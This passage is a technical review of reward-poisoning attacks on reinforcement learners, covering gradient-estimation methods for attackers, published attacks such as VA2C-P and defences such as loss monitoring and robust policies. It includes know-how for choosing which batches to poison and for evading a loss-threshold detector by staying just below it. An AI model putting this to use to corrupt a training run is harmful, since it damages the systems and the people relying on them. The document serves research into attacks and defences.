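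The performance formula above counts later rewards in the episode through G_t, so it avoids this mistake if some episode in the batch reached s10, but often none did. Suppose that a0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a1 gives 0 and moves the learner one state along, until a1 in s10 gives 1,000 and ends the episode. A learner that picks each action half the time receives the 1,000 once in 1,024 episodes on average, so 98% of batches of 16 episodes don't include it. In those batches, every episode has a total reward of 1. Discounting makes an early 1 worth more than a late one, so a1 looks slightly worse than a0, and the attacker encourages a1.

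If the attack raises the probability of a1 from 0.5 to 0.6 in every state, the learner's expected total reward rises from 1.98 to 7.04. The learner then finds the reward of 1,000 about once in 165 episodes. Once it does, an honest update makes a1 still more probable, and the attacker has to use later attacks to undo the effect of the first.

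## Estimating the gradient with fewer updates

For a batch of 80 rewards, one direct gradient takes 81 updates, because each perturbed update changes a single reward. An attacker who changes all the rewards at once in a random direction gets a rough estimate of every slope from two updates. Two runs can even give an accurate gradient if the learner finds an exact maximum of its objective and the attacker perturbs that objective instead of the rewards.

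### Changing every reward at once

Let v be a list of d random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker runs the update on r + Δv and on r − Δv, and uses the same two results for every slope:

∂η/∂r_i ≈ v_i · [η(r + Δv) − η(r − Δv)] / 2Δ.

James Spall, who published the main theory in 1992, called this simultaneous perturbation. For small Δ, the fraction is the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by its own sign. Multiplying by v_i cancels the sign on the i-th term, leaving the slope the attacker wants. The other terms keep random signs, so they average to zero over many draws of v.

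In the two-action case with Δ = 0.1, the direction (1, −1) gives the reward lists (1.1, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.1). Performance is 0.7685 after training with the first and 0.6900 after the second, so the estimate is (0.393, −0.393). The direction (1, 1) leaves the gap between the rewards unchanged, so the estimate is (0, 0). The average of the two estimates is (0.196, −0.196), close to the exact gradient of (0.197, −0.197). Neither estimate is accurate alone, because the first is about twice the exact gradient and the second is zero.

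The error grows with the number of rewards. Write g for the true gradient and ignore noise and curvature, so that the estimate is (g·v)v. Its squared length is d(g·v)², because v has squared length d, and (g·v)² averages ‖g‖². The average squared length of the estimate is therefore d‖g‖². Since the estimate equals g on average, its expected squared error is

d‖g‖² − ‖g‖² = (d − 1)‖g‖².

Averaging K independent directions divides the expected squared error by K. For 80 rewards, averaging 79 directions brings the typical error down to the length of the gradient, and averaging 7,900 brings it down to a tenth of that. Changing one reward at a time gives the whole gradient almost exactly after 80 differences. Random directions therefore need at least on the order of d pairs of updates to give a comparable estimate.

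An attacker who moves the rewards a fixed distance needs only the direction of the gradient, which is easier to estimate than its length. For 80 rewards, the table shows how much of the best possible reduction in performance this attacker can expect if performance is nearly linear within the attack limit and the runs have no noise.

| Random directions | Updates | Share of the best reduction |
|---|---|---|
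| 1 | 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 80 | 160 | 71% |
| 800 | 1,600 | 95% |

Noise adds less error when the attacker changes all the rewards at once. If each run has independent noise of variance s², 80 central differences taken one reward at a time have a total squared error of 40s²/Δ². When the attacker averages 80 sign directions, noise contributes only s²/(2Δ²) for the same 160 updates, because every update carries information about every reward. The attacker can also remove the error from choosing directions at random by using 80 lists of signs in which any two lists agree in exactly half their positions. Averaging over such a set recovers a linear function's gradient exactly. The directions (1, −1) and (1, 1) form such a set for two rewards, which is why their average was correct. However, changing all 80 rewards by Δ moves the list a distance of 8.9Δ, so curvature and thresholds in the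 learner's update can cause larger errors.

Spall's method was meant for long searches. It takes a step after trying each random direction, and the errors average out over thousands of steps. It can then need about as many steps as a search that measures every slope, with a fraction of the measurements per step. A reward attack on one batch is usually a short search. In the two-action example, a single accurate gradient took the attacker almost to the best rewards within the limit. Many small steps in random directions would cover roughly the same ground as one step along their average, so the attacker would save few measurements.

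### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies use normally distributed random numbers instead of signs. If u is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, then

gradient of E[η(r + Δu)] = E[η(r + Δu) · u] / Δ.

The left side is the gradient of the smoothed performance, which is η averaged over random changes to the rewards. This gradient exists even where η jumps. For the greedy two-action learner, whose slope is zero, smoothing with Δ = 0.5 gives a slope of 0.208 in r1. *Hard-Thresholding Meets Evolution Strategies in Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, de Vazelhes and colleagues, 2024) proves that if |η| never exceeds B, the gradient of the smoothed performance changes at a rate of at most (d + 1)B/Δ², however many jumps η has.

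The formula needs only one run per direction, but it multiplies u by the whole performance instead of a difference. In the smooth two-action case with Δ = 0.1, each estimate is about 7.3 times u, while the slope is 0.197. Reducing the scatter to the size of the slope requires averaging about 1,400 directions. In the variance bound of Gao and colleagues, the part due to the choice of n directions is dB²/(nΔ²), which depends on the size of performance, not its slope. Subtracting the baseline η(r) from each run removes most of this variance without changing the average. For small Δ, the expected squared error of one direction is then (d + 1)‖g‖², slightly larger than with signs.

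Evolution strategies are most useful where an exact derivative is hardest to get, such as the effect of a choice on a whole training run. Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, used them to learn a loss function for training simulated robots. A neural network computed the loss from the learner's recent experience, and the goal was to find network parameters that led to high rewards at the end of training. Each round went as follows:

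1. Draw 64 random directions and add each to the current parameters of the loss.
2. Give each of the 64 perturbed losses to four workers. Each worker draws a random version of the task and trains a new policy from scratch with its loss.
3. Measure the reward each trained policy earns, and average over the four workers.
4. Move the loss parameters along the 64 directions, weighted by how well each one did.

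In practice, they used the rank of each loss in step 4 instead of its raw reward. They ran 5,000 rounds with 256 workers, or 1.28 million training runs, each thousands of steps long. For the first 500 rounds they also mixed in an ordinary loss such as PPO's, with a weight that fell gradually to zero.

Policies trained with the learned loss improved faster and reached higher rewards than policies trained with PPO on the same families of tasks. In several tasks, the final training used no rewards. Houthooft and colleagues had tuned PPO only moderately, though, and note that it performs poorly with the small batches they used. The learned loss also depended on the length of training it had evolved on. When they trained a simulated hopping robot for longer, its performance declined and then collapsed. They fixed this by starting every training run during the evolution from a random policy among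 those trained in earlier rounds.

An attacker could evolve a rule for changing rewards in the same way, to estimate the rule's effect on the learner at the end of training rather than only on the next policy. The attacker would need a simulator to train the learner repeatedly.

Later work on learned losses has partly moved away from gradient estimates. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Co-Reyes and colleagues searched over losses written as symbolic formulas. Their algorithm changes formulas at random, keeps the better ones, and discards the oldest instead of the worst, so that one lucky result cannot keep a formula in the search. Starting from scratch, it rediscovered the loss of DQN, a well-known algorithm for learning the value of actions. Gao and colleagues instead apply evolution strategies directly to a policy's parameters. After every step, they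 set all but the largest parameters to zero to limit the noise from inputs irrelevant to the task.

### Perturbing the learner's objective

If the learner finds an exact maximum of J, the attacker can obtain all d slopes from two runs. The attacker first lets the learner maximise J and calls the result θ_0. The attacker then lets it maximise J + βη, for a small number β, and calls the result θ_β. The slopes are

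dη/dr_i ≈ [∂J/∂r_i at θ_β − ∂J/∂r_i at θ_0] / β,

where ∂J/∂r_i is the rate at which the objective changes with the i-th reward when the policy stays fixed. Backpropagation gives all d of these rates at once.

The proof differentiates one function in two orders. Let M(r, β) be the largest value of J + βη that any parameters achieve. A small change in β affects M directly, at the rate η(θ_β). It also moves the maximiser, but at a maximum the slope in θ is zero, so this movement has no effect to first order. The same argument works for a small change in a reward. Therefore

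∂M/∂β = η(θ_β) and ∂M/∂r_i = ∂J/∂r_i at θ_β.

If M is smooth, the order of differentiation does not matter, so differentiating the first expression with respect to r_i gives the same result as differentiating the second with respect to β. At β = 0, dη/dr_i therefore equals the rate at which ∂J/∂r_i changes with β, which the difference above approximates.

For the two-action learner with an entropy bonus, J is p·r1 + (1 − p)·r2 + H(p) and η is p. Adding βη is the same as adding β to r1, so the maximum is at p = σ(r1 − r2 + β). With β = 0.1, p rises from 0.7311 to 0.7503. Since ∂J/∂r1 is p and ∂J/∂r2 is 1 − p, the estimated gradient is (0.192, −0.192). It is 2% too short but has exactly the right direction, which the direct gradient, (0.1920, −0.2011), does not. Two runs would still be enough if there were a thousand actions.

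The formula works because influence in this problem is symmetric. If pushing the learner towards better performance makes it choose action 1 more often, then increasing the reward for action 1 improves its performance at the same rate.

This method requires changing what the learner maximises, so an attacker who can only run f as a closed box cannot use it. The change is easy to make for a policy gradient objective, because the performance estimate from the previous section weights each action by the same probability ratio w_t as the learner's objective does. Ignoring clipping, adding β times that estimate to the objective is the same as adding β(G_t − V(s_t)) to each action's advantage.

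Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, derived the same identity for neural networks that settle into a minimum-energy state, where β nudges the output towards the right answer. *Energy-based learning algorithms for analog computing* (2023) describes a central version with one run at β and one at −β. In the two-action case, this version gives a slope of 0.19655, and the exact slope is 0.19661. *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (2026) derives the identity again for electrical networks.

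Even when β is not small, the estimate is the exact gradient of a slightly different quantity, [M(r, β) − M(r, 0)]/β. *Quantum Equilibrium Propagation* (2024) points out that the corresponding quantity for energy networks is below the true cost for one sign of β and above it for the other, and that training works significantly better with the sign that puts it above. For an attacker, a positive β gives an upper bound on performance, so pushing the bound down to some level guarantees that performance is no higher than that level. In the two-action case with β = 0.1, the bound is 0.741 and true performance is 0.731.

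### When the learner stops early

The identity also holds at saddle points, as *Quantum Equilibrium Propagation* notes. It requires the slope of J to be zero at the learner's final parameters. If the learner stops before reaching a maximum, the slope is not zero, so moving the parameters changes J to first order and the proof fails.

The error appears in the two-action case if performance is p² instead of p, as when an episode pays 1 only if the learner picks action 1 twice. Suppose one learner maximises the objective with the entropy bonus exactly, and another takes a single vanilla policy gradient step from p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 4. Both end at p = σ(r1 − r2) = 0.731, with a true slope in r1 of 0.287. With a tiny β, the identity gives 0.287 for the exact maximiser but 0.197 for the single step. The nudge's effect on the single step depends on how fast p² rises at the starting point,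 where the rate is 1, while the true slope depends on the rate at the endpoint, which is 1.46. If performance had a peak between the two points, the estimate would have the wrong sign. With η = p, the rate is 1 everywhere, so the identity happens to work for both learners.

PPO takes several hundred steps and then stops whether or not it has reached a maximum. Clipping causes a second problem. In the two-action PPO case, both samples end up beyond their clipping limits, where the objective no longer depends on the policy. The rate ∂J/∂r1 is then 0.1 after both the ordinary run and the nudged run, so the identity gives a slope of 0, while the true slope is 0.113. In a larger batch, every sample that is beyond its limit in both runs likewise adds nothing to the difference. Someone attacking a PPO learner would need to check some of the slopes against the direct gradient.

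Stopping close to the maximum does less harm. Zucchet, von Oswald and colleagues (2021), in *A contrastive rule for meta-learning*, bound the error when both runs end within a distance δ of the exact solutions. Under convexity and smoothness assumptions, it is at most

C · [δ(1 + β)/β + β/(1 + β)],

for some constant C. The first term is the unfinished optimisation, magnified by the division by β, and the second is the ordinary bias of a finite difference. The best β is close to √δ, and the bound is then 2C√δ. To halve it, the attacker has to bring both runs four times closer to their exact solutions. Making β smaller without running the optimisation for longer makes the estimate worse.

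Zucchet and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images. They used it to adjust a separate penalty on each of the network's weights so that the trained network would do well on held-out images. The table compares the method with other ways of computing the same gradient.

| Method | Held-out images used for tuning | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs, the second nudged | 74.4% | 66.9% |
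| Backpropagation through 200 of 5,000 training steps | 73.2% | 65.4% |
| Best of three implicit methods | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| One penalty shared by all weights | 60.1% | 60.1% |

Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption, and these runs were not exact, so the method tolerates some departure from the theory. A longer first run gave better results, consistent with the bound. Backpropagation through all 5,000 steps needed too much memory to be included in the comparison. One of the experiments involved rewards, but it trained a network to predict the rewards of randomly chosen actions and left out the policy updates that cause problems in PPO.

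### Learners that choose among discrete options

Researchers in structured prediction were already using the identity for a harder case, in which a predictor chooses the highest-scoring of many discrete options, such as all the ways to match two sets of points. McAllester, Hazan and Keshet introduced the method in 2010 as direct loss minimisation. It finds the option with the highest score and the option with the highest sum of score and ε times loss, where ε is small. The difference between the gradients of the two options' scores, divided by ε, estimates the gradient of the expected loss. The method needs only these two searches, even when the number of options is very large.

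For a single example, the winning option usually stays the same, so the difference is zero. The method relies on averaging over many examples, a few of which are close to a tie. Cohen Indelman and Hazan prove the formula by the same exchange of derivatives as above, and show that it requires a unique winner. If all the parameters are zero, every option has the same score, and the estimated gradient can be zero even when the true gradient is not.

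*Direct Optimization through arg max for Discrete Variational Auto-Encoder* (Lorberbom, Gane and colleagues, 2018) adds Gumbel noise to the scores, which makes the average smooth even for a single example. In the two-action case, this is the greedy learner with noisy rewards. Adding βη with β = 0.1 changes the choice in 1.9% of runs, as adding 0.1 to r1 did. The estimated gradient is (10, −10) in those runs and (0, 0) in the rest. The average is again (0.192, −0.192), but the estimates vary as widely as those of the direct gradient with shared noise. Lorberbom and colleagues describe the same pattern when ε is small, with estimates either zero or very large, and they keep ε at 0.1 or more. Too much noise can hide real differences in score, so Cohen Indelman and Hazan train the amount of noise along with the scores.

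Also in 2010, Domke, in *Implicit Differentiation by Perturbation*, worked with the probabilities of the options instead of a single winner. He perturbs the inputs and leaves the objective unchanged. In terms of rewards, the attacker first finds how performance changes with the probability of each action, then adds β times those rates to the rewards. In the two-action case the rates are (1, 0), so the second run uses rewards of (1.1, 0). The change in the two probabilities, divided by β, is again (0.192, −0.192). This works because the learner's response is symmetric when its objective has an entropy bonus. Raising r1 changes the probability of action 2 as much as raising r2 changes the probability of action 1. An attacker could use this version without access to the learner's objective, but only against a learner with that symmetry. Domke's method also works when the program computes the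 probabilities only approximately.

### Finite differences in two-level optimisation

The attacker's problem nests one optimisation inside another, and recent research on such two-level problems has arrived at the same estimate. Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, designed F²SA to avoid second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models. The method penalises the inner solution for falling short of its optimum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, show that F²SA's gradient estimate is a forward difference in β, where 1/β is the weight of the penalty.

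A central difference improves the estimate by using solutions to the inner problem at β and −β instead of at β and 0. This takes no more computation, and the bias falls as β² if the problem is smooth enough. Chen and colleagues extend this to differences of any order q, which combine about q solutions and have a bias that falls as β^q.

They measure the benefit by the number of noisy gradient evaluations needed to find a point where the outer gradient is shorter than a tolerance τ. The count for order q is τ^(−4−2/q), up to logarithmic factors:

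- To keep the bias below τ, β must be about τ^(1/q).
- Dividing by β magnifies the noise, so each estimate has to average about 1/(β²τ²) noisy gradients.
- The outer search takes about 1/τ² steps.

Halving the tolerance therefore takes 64 times as many evaluations with forward differences, 32 times as many with central differences and about 18 times as many with differences of order 10. As the order increases, this factor approaches 16, the same as for ordinary noisy optimisation without an inner problem.

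In *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, Pan and Yang (2026) prove that no method restricted to noisy first derivatives can improve on the exponent −4 − 2/q under their assumptions. Their algorithm reaches this exponent without the logarithmic factors. It takes one inner step per outer step, and it replaces the second derivatives in the implicit function formula with finite differences instead of nudging the inner objective.

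The limit applies when the noise at different points is independent. An earlier method, FdeHBO, reuses the same random sample at several points, much like shared random seeds. With further techniques for reducing variance, it needs only about τ^(−3) evaluations. Like the results on common random numbers, this result requires the noisy gradients themselves to change smoothly.

One of Chen and colleagues' example problems is close to reward poisoning in reverse. A training set contains corrupted examples, and the outer problem gives each example a weight so that the trained model does well on clean data. Each weight multiplies one term of the learner's objective, as each reward does in a policy gradient, and two runs give the slopes for all the weights. For inner problems with linear inequality constraints, *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) gives a finite-difference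 method with an error proportional to the size of the perturbation.

The guarantees of Chen and colleagues and of Pan and Yang apply only when the inner problem is strongly convex, so they don't cover PPO with a neural network policy. Researchers use these methods more widely in practice. Chen and colleagues ran only 10 steps on each inner problem in their main experiment, and they cite earlier work that used F²SA in training a language model with 32 billion parameters.

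## Published poisoning attacks and the defences tested against them

Yang and colleagues used the direct gradient method against two small image classifiers, and Sun and colleagues used it in attacks on four reinforcement learning algorithms. The attacks in both papers did serious damage, but neither paper compares its estimated gradients with exact ones.

### One poisoned image per attack

On MNIST, Yang and colleagues attacked a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, which classified 96.82% of images correctly. On CIFAR-10, they attacked LeNet, an early convolutional network, which reached 71.20%. They put little effort into tuning either network. Each attack gave the network one poisoned image.

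They compared the direct gradient with their own faster method, in which a second network, the generator, produces the poisoned image. The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and the attacker trains it in advance. In each round, the generator produces an image, the classifier updates on it, and the attacker adjusts the generator. Each round takes one classifier update, while the direct gradient needs one for every pixel.

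The adjustment depends on whether the loss on normal images rose since the last round, and on the gradient of that loss with respect to the normal images. This gradient measures how changes to the normal images would affect the loss, not how the poisoned image changed the weights. The method is therefore better understood as a heuristic search than as an implicit calculation of the troublesome second derivative, which is how Yang and colleagues describe it.

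The table gives the average time to produce one poisoned image and the lowest accuracy the classifier reached. The group size is the number of normal images on which the attacker measures the loss.

| Dataset and group size | Direct gradient: time | Direct gradient: accuracy | Generator: time | Generator: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 345.85 s | 8.84% | 3.88 s | 16.59% |
| MNIST, 100 | 36.18 s | 9.64% | 3.41 s | 17.03% |
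| MNIST, 10 | 4.18 s | 9.67% | 3.84 s | 16.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 3,447.8 s | 20.51% | 14.40 s | 20.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 580.70 s | 20.91% | 11.69 s | 20.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 259.60 s | 20.81% | 12.56 s | 23.40% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would be right about 10% of the time. The direct gradient reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to that level with a single image.

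With groups of 1,000, the generator was 89 times faster than the direct gradient on MNIST and 239 times faster on CIFAR-10. Those ratios overstate its advantage, because the direct gradient did not need such large groups. Cutting the group from 1,000 to 10 made the direct gradient 83 times faster on MNIST and 13 times faster on CIFAR-10, and changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point. With groups of 10 on MNIST, the two methods took almost the same time and the direct gradient did more damage. With small groups, however, accuracy fell less steadily from round to round, and attacks that started from random noise instead of a real image left the final accuracy higher.

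The CIFAR-10 times were roughly 250 seconds plus 3.2 seconds for each normal image in the group, so with a group of 1,000, testing the updated networks took more than 90% of the time. With a group of 10, updating the networks took most of the time, and the direct gradient still took 21 times as long as the generator.

A higher loss did not always mean more mistakes. With groups of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, the generator raised the average loss on normal images to 7.34 and the direct gradient to 4.37, yet the two accuracies were almost equal. The loss on a misclassified image can keep rising as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so an attacker who maximises the loss may spend many rounds making existing mistakes worse.

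Later researchers have paid more attention to the generator than to the baseline. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the paper among attacks that aim to degrade a model's overall performance and describes it as a generative framework.

### Why a step on one image exaggerates the danger

In these experiments the classifier took its gradient step on the poisoned image alone, so even an image the attacker had not optimised did great harm. With a group size of 100, the unmodified starting image cut the MNIST network's accuracy to about 70%. Large training sets often contain some wrong labels, but each one normally reduces a network's accuracy by much less than this.

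Ordinary training dilutes the effect of a poisoned example by averaging each gradient over a batch and by taking later steps on normal data, which move the weights back. A model with one weight, w, shows the size of both effects. Let the loss be w²/2 on a normal example, which is lowest at w = 0, and (w − 10)²/2 on the poisoned example. The learner starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5.

- A step on the poisoned example alone moves w to 5 and raises the normal loss from 0 to 12.5.
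- A step on a batch of 99 normal examples and the poisoned one moves w to 0.05 and raises the normal loss to 0.00125.
- If the learner takes the first of these steps and then ten steps on normal examples, w falls from 5 to about 0.005.

Even if one example in every hundred stays poisoned throughout training, w settles at 0.1, where the normal loss is 0.005. The learning rate also matters because a large one magnifies the effect of a single step. Yang and colleagues do not report the learning rate they used.

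They acknowledge that regular retraining of a much larger network could weaken the attack. Deep networks can also memorise poisoned examples with little effect on their performance on normal ones, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The one-weight model lacks this defence. The 8.84% figure therefore shows how much one update on one image can affect a small network, but is weak evidence of what one poisoned image would do in a training set of 60,000.

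A reward poisoner's changes are diluted less within a batch, because the poisoner can change every reward the learner is about to use. The difficulty comes later, when the learner collects new data and updates on unaltered rewards.

### Attacks on four reinforcement learners

Sun and colleagues attacked vanilla policy gradient, A2C, PPO and ACKTR, which is similar to A2C but uses an estimate of curvature to scale its steps. They used tasks from Gym, a standard collection of test environments. Besides CartPole, these included LunarLander, in which the learner lands a spacecraft, and Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, in which simulated robots learn to run or hop forwards. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

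Their full attack is called Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison, or VA2C-P. They compared it with three alternatives:

- no poisoning;
- random poisoning, which picks batches at random and moves the rewards in an arbitrary direction by the full attack power;
- AC-P, which calculates its changes in the same way as VA2C-P but picks the batches at random.

The paper plots reward during training but gives no tables of final scores. AC-P lowered the learners' rewards more than random poisoning did, and VA2C-P did better than AC-P in almost all cases. These attackers could see the learner's parameters. A black-box attack did less damage but still worked.

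The same calculation works for recorded states and actions as well as rewards. An attacker who could choose among all three for each batch did much better than one restricted to a single kind. Sun and colleagues also attacked soft actor-critic, which learns from a store of old experience instead of only the latest batch. The attacker changed each sample the learner drew from the store, and again reduced the learner's reward significantly.

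In targeted attacks on CartPole and LunarLander, the attacker wanted the learner to always go right. Sun and colleagues measured how often the learner's actions matched this target, and VA2C-P raised that share with fairly small changes. They compared it with an adapted version of an earlier attack on deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action and normally take the best one. The earlier attack alters each new state just enough to make the target action look best. It mostly failed here, even with much larger changes. Policy gradient learners pick actions at random according to their probabilities, so a learner that gives the target action a probability of 0.51 still picks another action 49% of the time.

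### What the comparison with random poisoning can show

Random poisoning often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the environment's uncertainty, since a change that looks harmful may lead to better data later. Another, simpler reason is that a small random change to a batch of 80 rewards has on average only about 9% of the effect of the best change of the same size, and half of all random changes raise the next policy's performance.

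Random poisoning is therefore a weak baseline. An estimated gradient 73 degrees away from the true one would still have 29% of the best possible effect, more than three times the average for a random change, and always in the harmful direction. The plots show that the attack's direction carries useful information, but not how accurate the direct gradient is.

The paper does not report the step size Δ or any test of the gradient's accuracy. Such a test was possible for vanilla policy gradient, because its derivative has a formula. AC-P uses both the direct gradient and the adversarial critic, so comparing it with random poisoning does not show how much each contributes. Comparing it with an attack that used the same critic and an exact gradient would have shown how much the finite differences reduced the damage.

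The results for actions also depend on how attack power is calculated. Sun and colleagues say that a power of 0.1 in CartPole lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in a batch, but their formula divides the number of flips by the square root of the number of actions. Under that formula, one flip in a batch of 80 requires a power of 0.112, so a power of 0.1 would allow no flips. Dividing by the number of actions instead would allow eight flips, which is the 10% they describe.

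### Choosing which batches to attack

VA2C-P attacks the batches in which poisoning would move the learner's next policy furthest. For batch k, it measures this as ψ_k, the distance between the honestly updated policy and the poisoned one, averaged over the states in the batch. With K batches in all, an attack budget of C and c attacks already made, the attacker poisons the batch if ψ_k is at least as large as the

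1 − (C − c)/(K − k)

quantile of all the distances so far, including ψ_k. Suppose the attacker may poison 100 of 1,000 batches and has used 40 attacks by batch 500. The formula gives 1 − 60/500 = 0.88, so the attacker poisons the batch if its distance is in the top 12%.

Under this rule, the attacker always poisons the first batch, because the first distance is the only one in the list. At the last batch, K − k is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Using K − k + 1, which counts the current batch among those remaining, would prevent this.

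The rule also works poorly if the distances drift, and the attacker cannot know in advance which way they will go. If they rise throughout training, each new one is the largest so far, so the attacker uses its whole budget on the first 100 batches. If they fall, it attacks once and then waits until only 99 batches remain.

### The stability radius

Sun and colleagues justify the rule with a measure they call the stability radius. For a given batch and current policy, it is the smallest attack power that can change the learner's next policy by more than δ:

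φ_δ = inf { ε : some change within power ε gives max over states of d(π′, π̌′) > δ }.

Here π′ is the policy after an honest update, π̌′ is the policy after a poisoned one, and d is the distance between their action probabilities in a state. If the radius is small, a weak attack is enough.

In the two-action case at r = (1, 0), an attack of power ε can lower r1 by ε and raise r2 by ε, which reduces the gap between them by 2ε. To change the smooth learner's probability of action 1 from 0.731 to 0.631, the attacker has to reduce the gap from 1 to 0.537, so the radius for δ = 0.1 is 0.23. The greedy learner does not change until the gap reaches zero, so its radius is 0.5 and it looks more stable. For δ = 0.4, the smooth learner looks more stable because its radius is 0.85, while the greedy learner's is still 0.5 because its policy changes completely when the gap reaches zero. Anyone who compares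 algorithms by their stability radius therefore has to decide first how large a policy change matters.

Their Proposition 2 turns the radius into a limit on lost performance. If the attack power is below the δ-stability radius, the poisoned policy's performance is lower than the honest policy's by at most

4δ²γA/(1 − γ)² + 2δ · (sum over states of g(s) · A(s)),

where A(s) is the size of the largest advantage in state s under the honest policy, A is the largest of these, and g(s) is the discounted number of visits to the state. The first term is the error bound from the earlier discussion of old data. The second is new, and the main text of the paper leaves it out, giving a limit proportional to δ² alone.

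That shorter version cannot be right. In the two-action case each episode has a single choice, so γ can be arbitrarily close to zero without affecting performance. The δ² term then vanishes, even though lowering the probability of the better action by δ lowers performance by exactly δ.

The missing term matters most for small policy changes. The visits g(s) add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. If the policy changes by one percentage point, the first term is about 4A and the second is at most 2A. For a tenth of a percentage point, they are about 0.04A and at most 0.2A. Below about half a percentage point, the second term can be larger than the first, and halving the policy change then roughly halves the limit instead of quartering it.

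The bound limits the harm from attacks below the radius, but it does not show that attacks above it are harmful, because they may move the policy a long way without lowering performance much. The attacker also never learns the exact radius. A successful attack shows only that the radius is no larger than the power used. A failed attack may just have been a poor one, so a developer who tries this attack on a learner and finds no effect has not shown that the learner is stable.

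### Several learners sharing a policy

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents train separately, and a server repeatedly combines their policies into one and sends it back to all of them. In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi study an attacker who changes one agent's rewards. Dilution weakens this attack too. If the server takes a plain average over ten agents, a change in one agent's parameters moves the shared policy by only a tenth as much.

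Ma and colleagues use a federated version of VA2C-P as one baseline. They argue that the attack weakens because each agent trains for only a few steps before the server replaces its policy, and the adversarial critic restarts each time. The critic therefore never learns the values well, a problem that more accurate finite differences would not correct.

One published attack targets reinforcement learning agents that share a critic through a server. The attacker trains two critics, both of which carry over what they learned in earlier rounds. The attacker uses the private critic to calculate the poisoned rewards and submits the public one to the server to corrupt the shared critic. The paper reports that the attack did more damage than the baselines in tests with vanilla policy gradient and PPO on tasks from CartPole to HalfCheetah. According to its analysis, the system is more vulnerable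 when the learning rate is larger and when fewer agents take part.

### Watching the loss

Yang and colleagues propose a defence along with their attacks. The defence records the loss on each new training example before the network learns from it, and counts a warning whenever the loss exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, it measures the network's accuracy on a set of trusted images. If the accuracy is abnormal, it raises an alarm; otherwise it resets the count to zero. This takes little extra computation, because training calculates the losses anyway.

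The defence was tested only on MNIST. In that test, randomly selected inputs with false labels all had a higher loss than the normal images, with a clear gap between the two groups. This makes the defence promising against crude attacks. It is weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows the threshold and chooses images with a loss just below it, since those images never trigger the accuracy check.

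The mathematics of the usual loss for classifiers shows how much such an attacker could still do. If the network gives an example's label the probability p, its cross-entropy loss is L = −ln p. In a gradient step, the push on the network's score for that label is proportional to

1 − p = 1 − e^(−L).

An example with a loss of 5 gives a push of 0.993, and one with a loss of 1 still gives 0.632. To limit the push to 0.1, the threshold would have to be about 0.105.

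A threshold that low would produce frequent false warnings, because the MNIST network misclassified about 3% of normal images. When it misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, so the loss is above 0.69. To avoid warnings on any of these images, a defender needs a threshold above 0.69, which lets through examples with half the maximum push. Other things being equal, the attacker can then compensate by inserting about twice as many images.

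Sun and colleagues do not test any defence, but some of their attacks on rewards would be easy to detect. In CartPole, the reward is exactly 1 at every step, so checking for any other value would reveal a changed reward. In tasks whose rewards vary from step to step, a change of 0.1 would be much harder to detect.

### A guarantee against minimal attacks

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make the learner adopt a target policy. Under the poisoned rewards, the target policy must outperform every other deterministic policy by a fixed margin. A learner that knows how such an attacker behaves can work out what the true rewards might have been.

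Take the two-action case with true rewards (1, 0), and suppose the attacker wants action 2 to win by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that does this gives (0.45, 0.55). A learner without a defence picks action 2 and earns 0. A defended learner notices that action 2 wins by exactly 0.1, which is what a minimal attack would produce. The true rewards could then be

(0.45 + α, 0.55 − α) for any α ≥ 0,

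where α = 0 means that nobody attacked. If the learner picks action 1 with probability p, it earns 0.55 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1). For p below 0.5, this has no lower limit as α grows. For p of 0.5 or more, the worst case is α = 0, which gives 0.55 − 0.1p. The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which earns 0.5 whatever α is. If there was no attack, the defence costs the learner 0.05.

In a larger environment the same reasoning gives a set of possible reward functions. Write R̂ for the poisoned rewards, and ψ for a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible true rewards are

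R = R̂ + sum of α_{s,a} · (ψ of the target policy changed to take action a in state s − ψ of the target policy), where every α_{s,a} ≥ 0.

The sum covers only the changes to the target policy that score below it by exactly the margin, because a minimal attacker would not put effort into alternatives that were already worse than that. The learner then picks the policy whose worst score over this set is highest, which it can find efficiently by linear programming. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The learner can calculate what the policy earns under the poisoned rewards, and this is a guaranteed minimum for what it earns under the true ones.

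In an example with four states in a chain, the best policy has a true score of 0.34, the defended learner has 0.03 and the attacker's target has −0.42. The paper's caption gives −0.42 as the target's score under the poisoned rewards and 0.11 as its true score, but these appear to be swapped. The text calls the defended learner's 0.03 an improvement, and the target is by design the best policy under the poisoned rewards.

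The guarantee does not cover the untargeted attacks of Sun and colleagues, which lower performance as far as the available power allows. The earlier attack on the two-action learner produced rewards of (0.8619, 0.1446). Action 1 still has the higher reward, by 0.72, so a defence that looks for a margin of 0.1 would accept the rewards unchanged. The defence also assumes a finite environment whose transition probabilities the learner knows. A learner that does not know the margin needs an upper limit on it.

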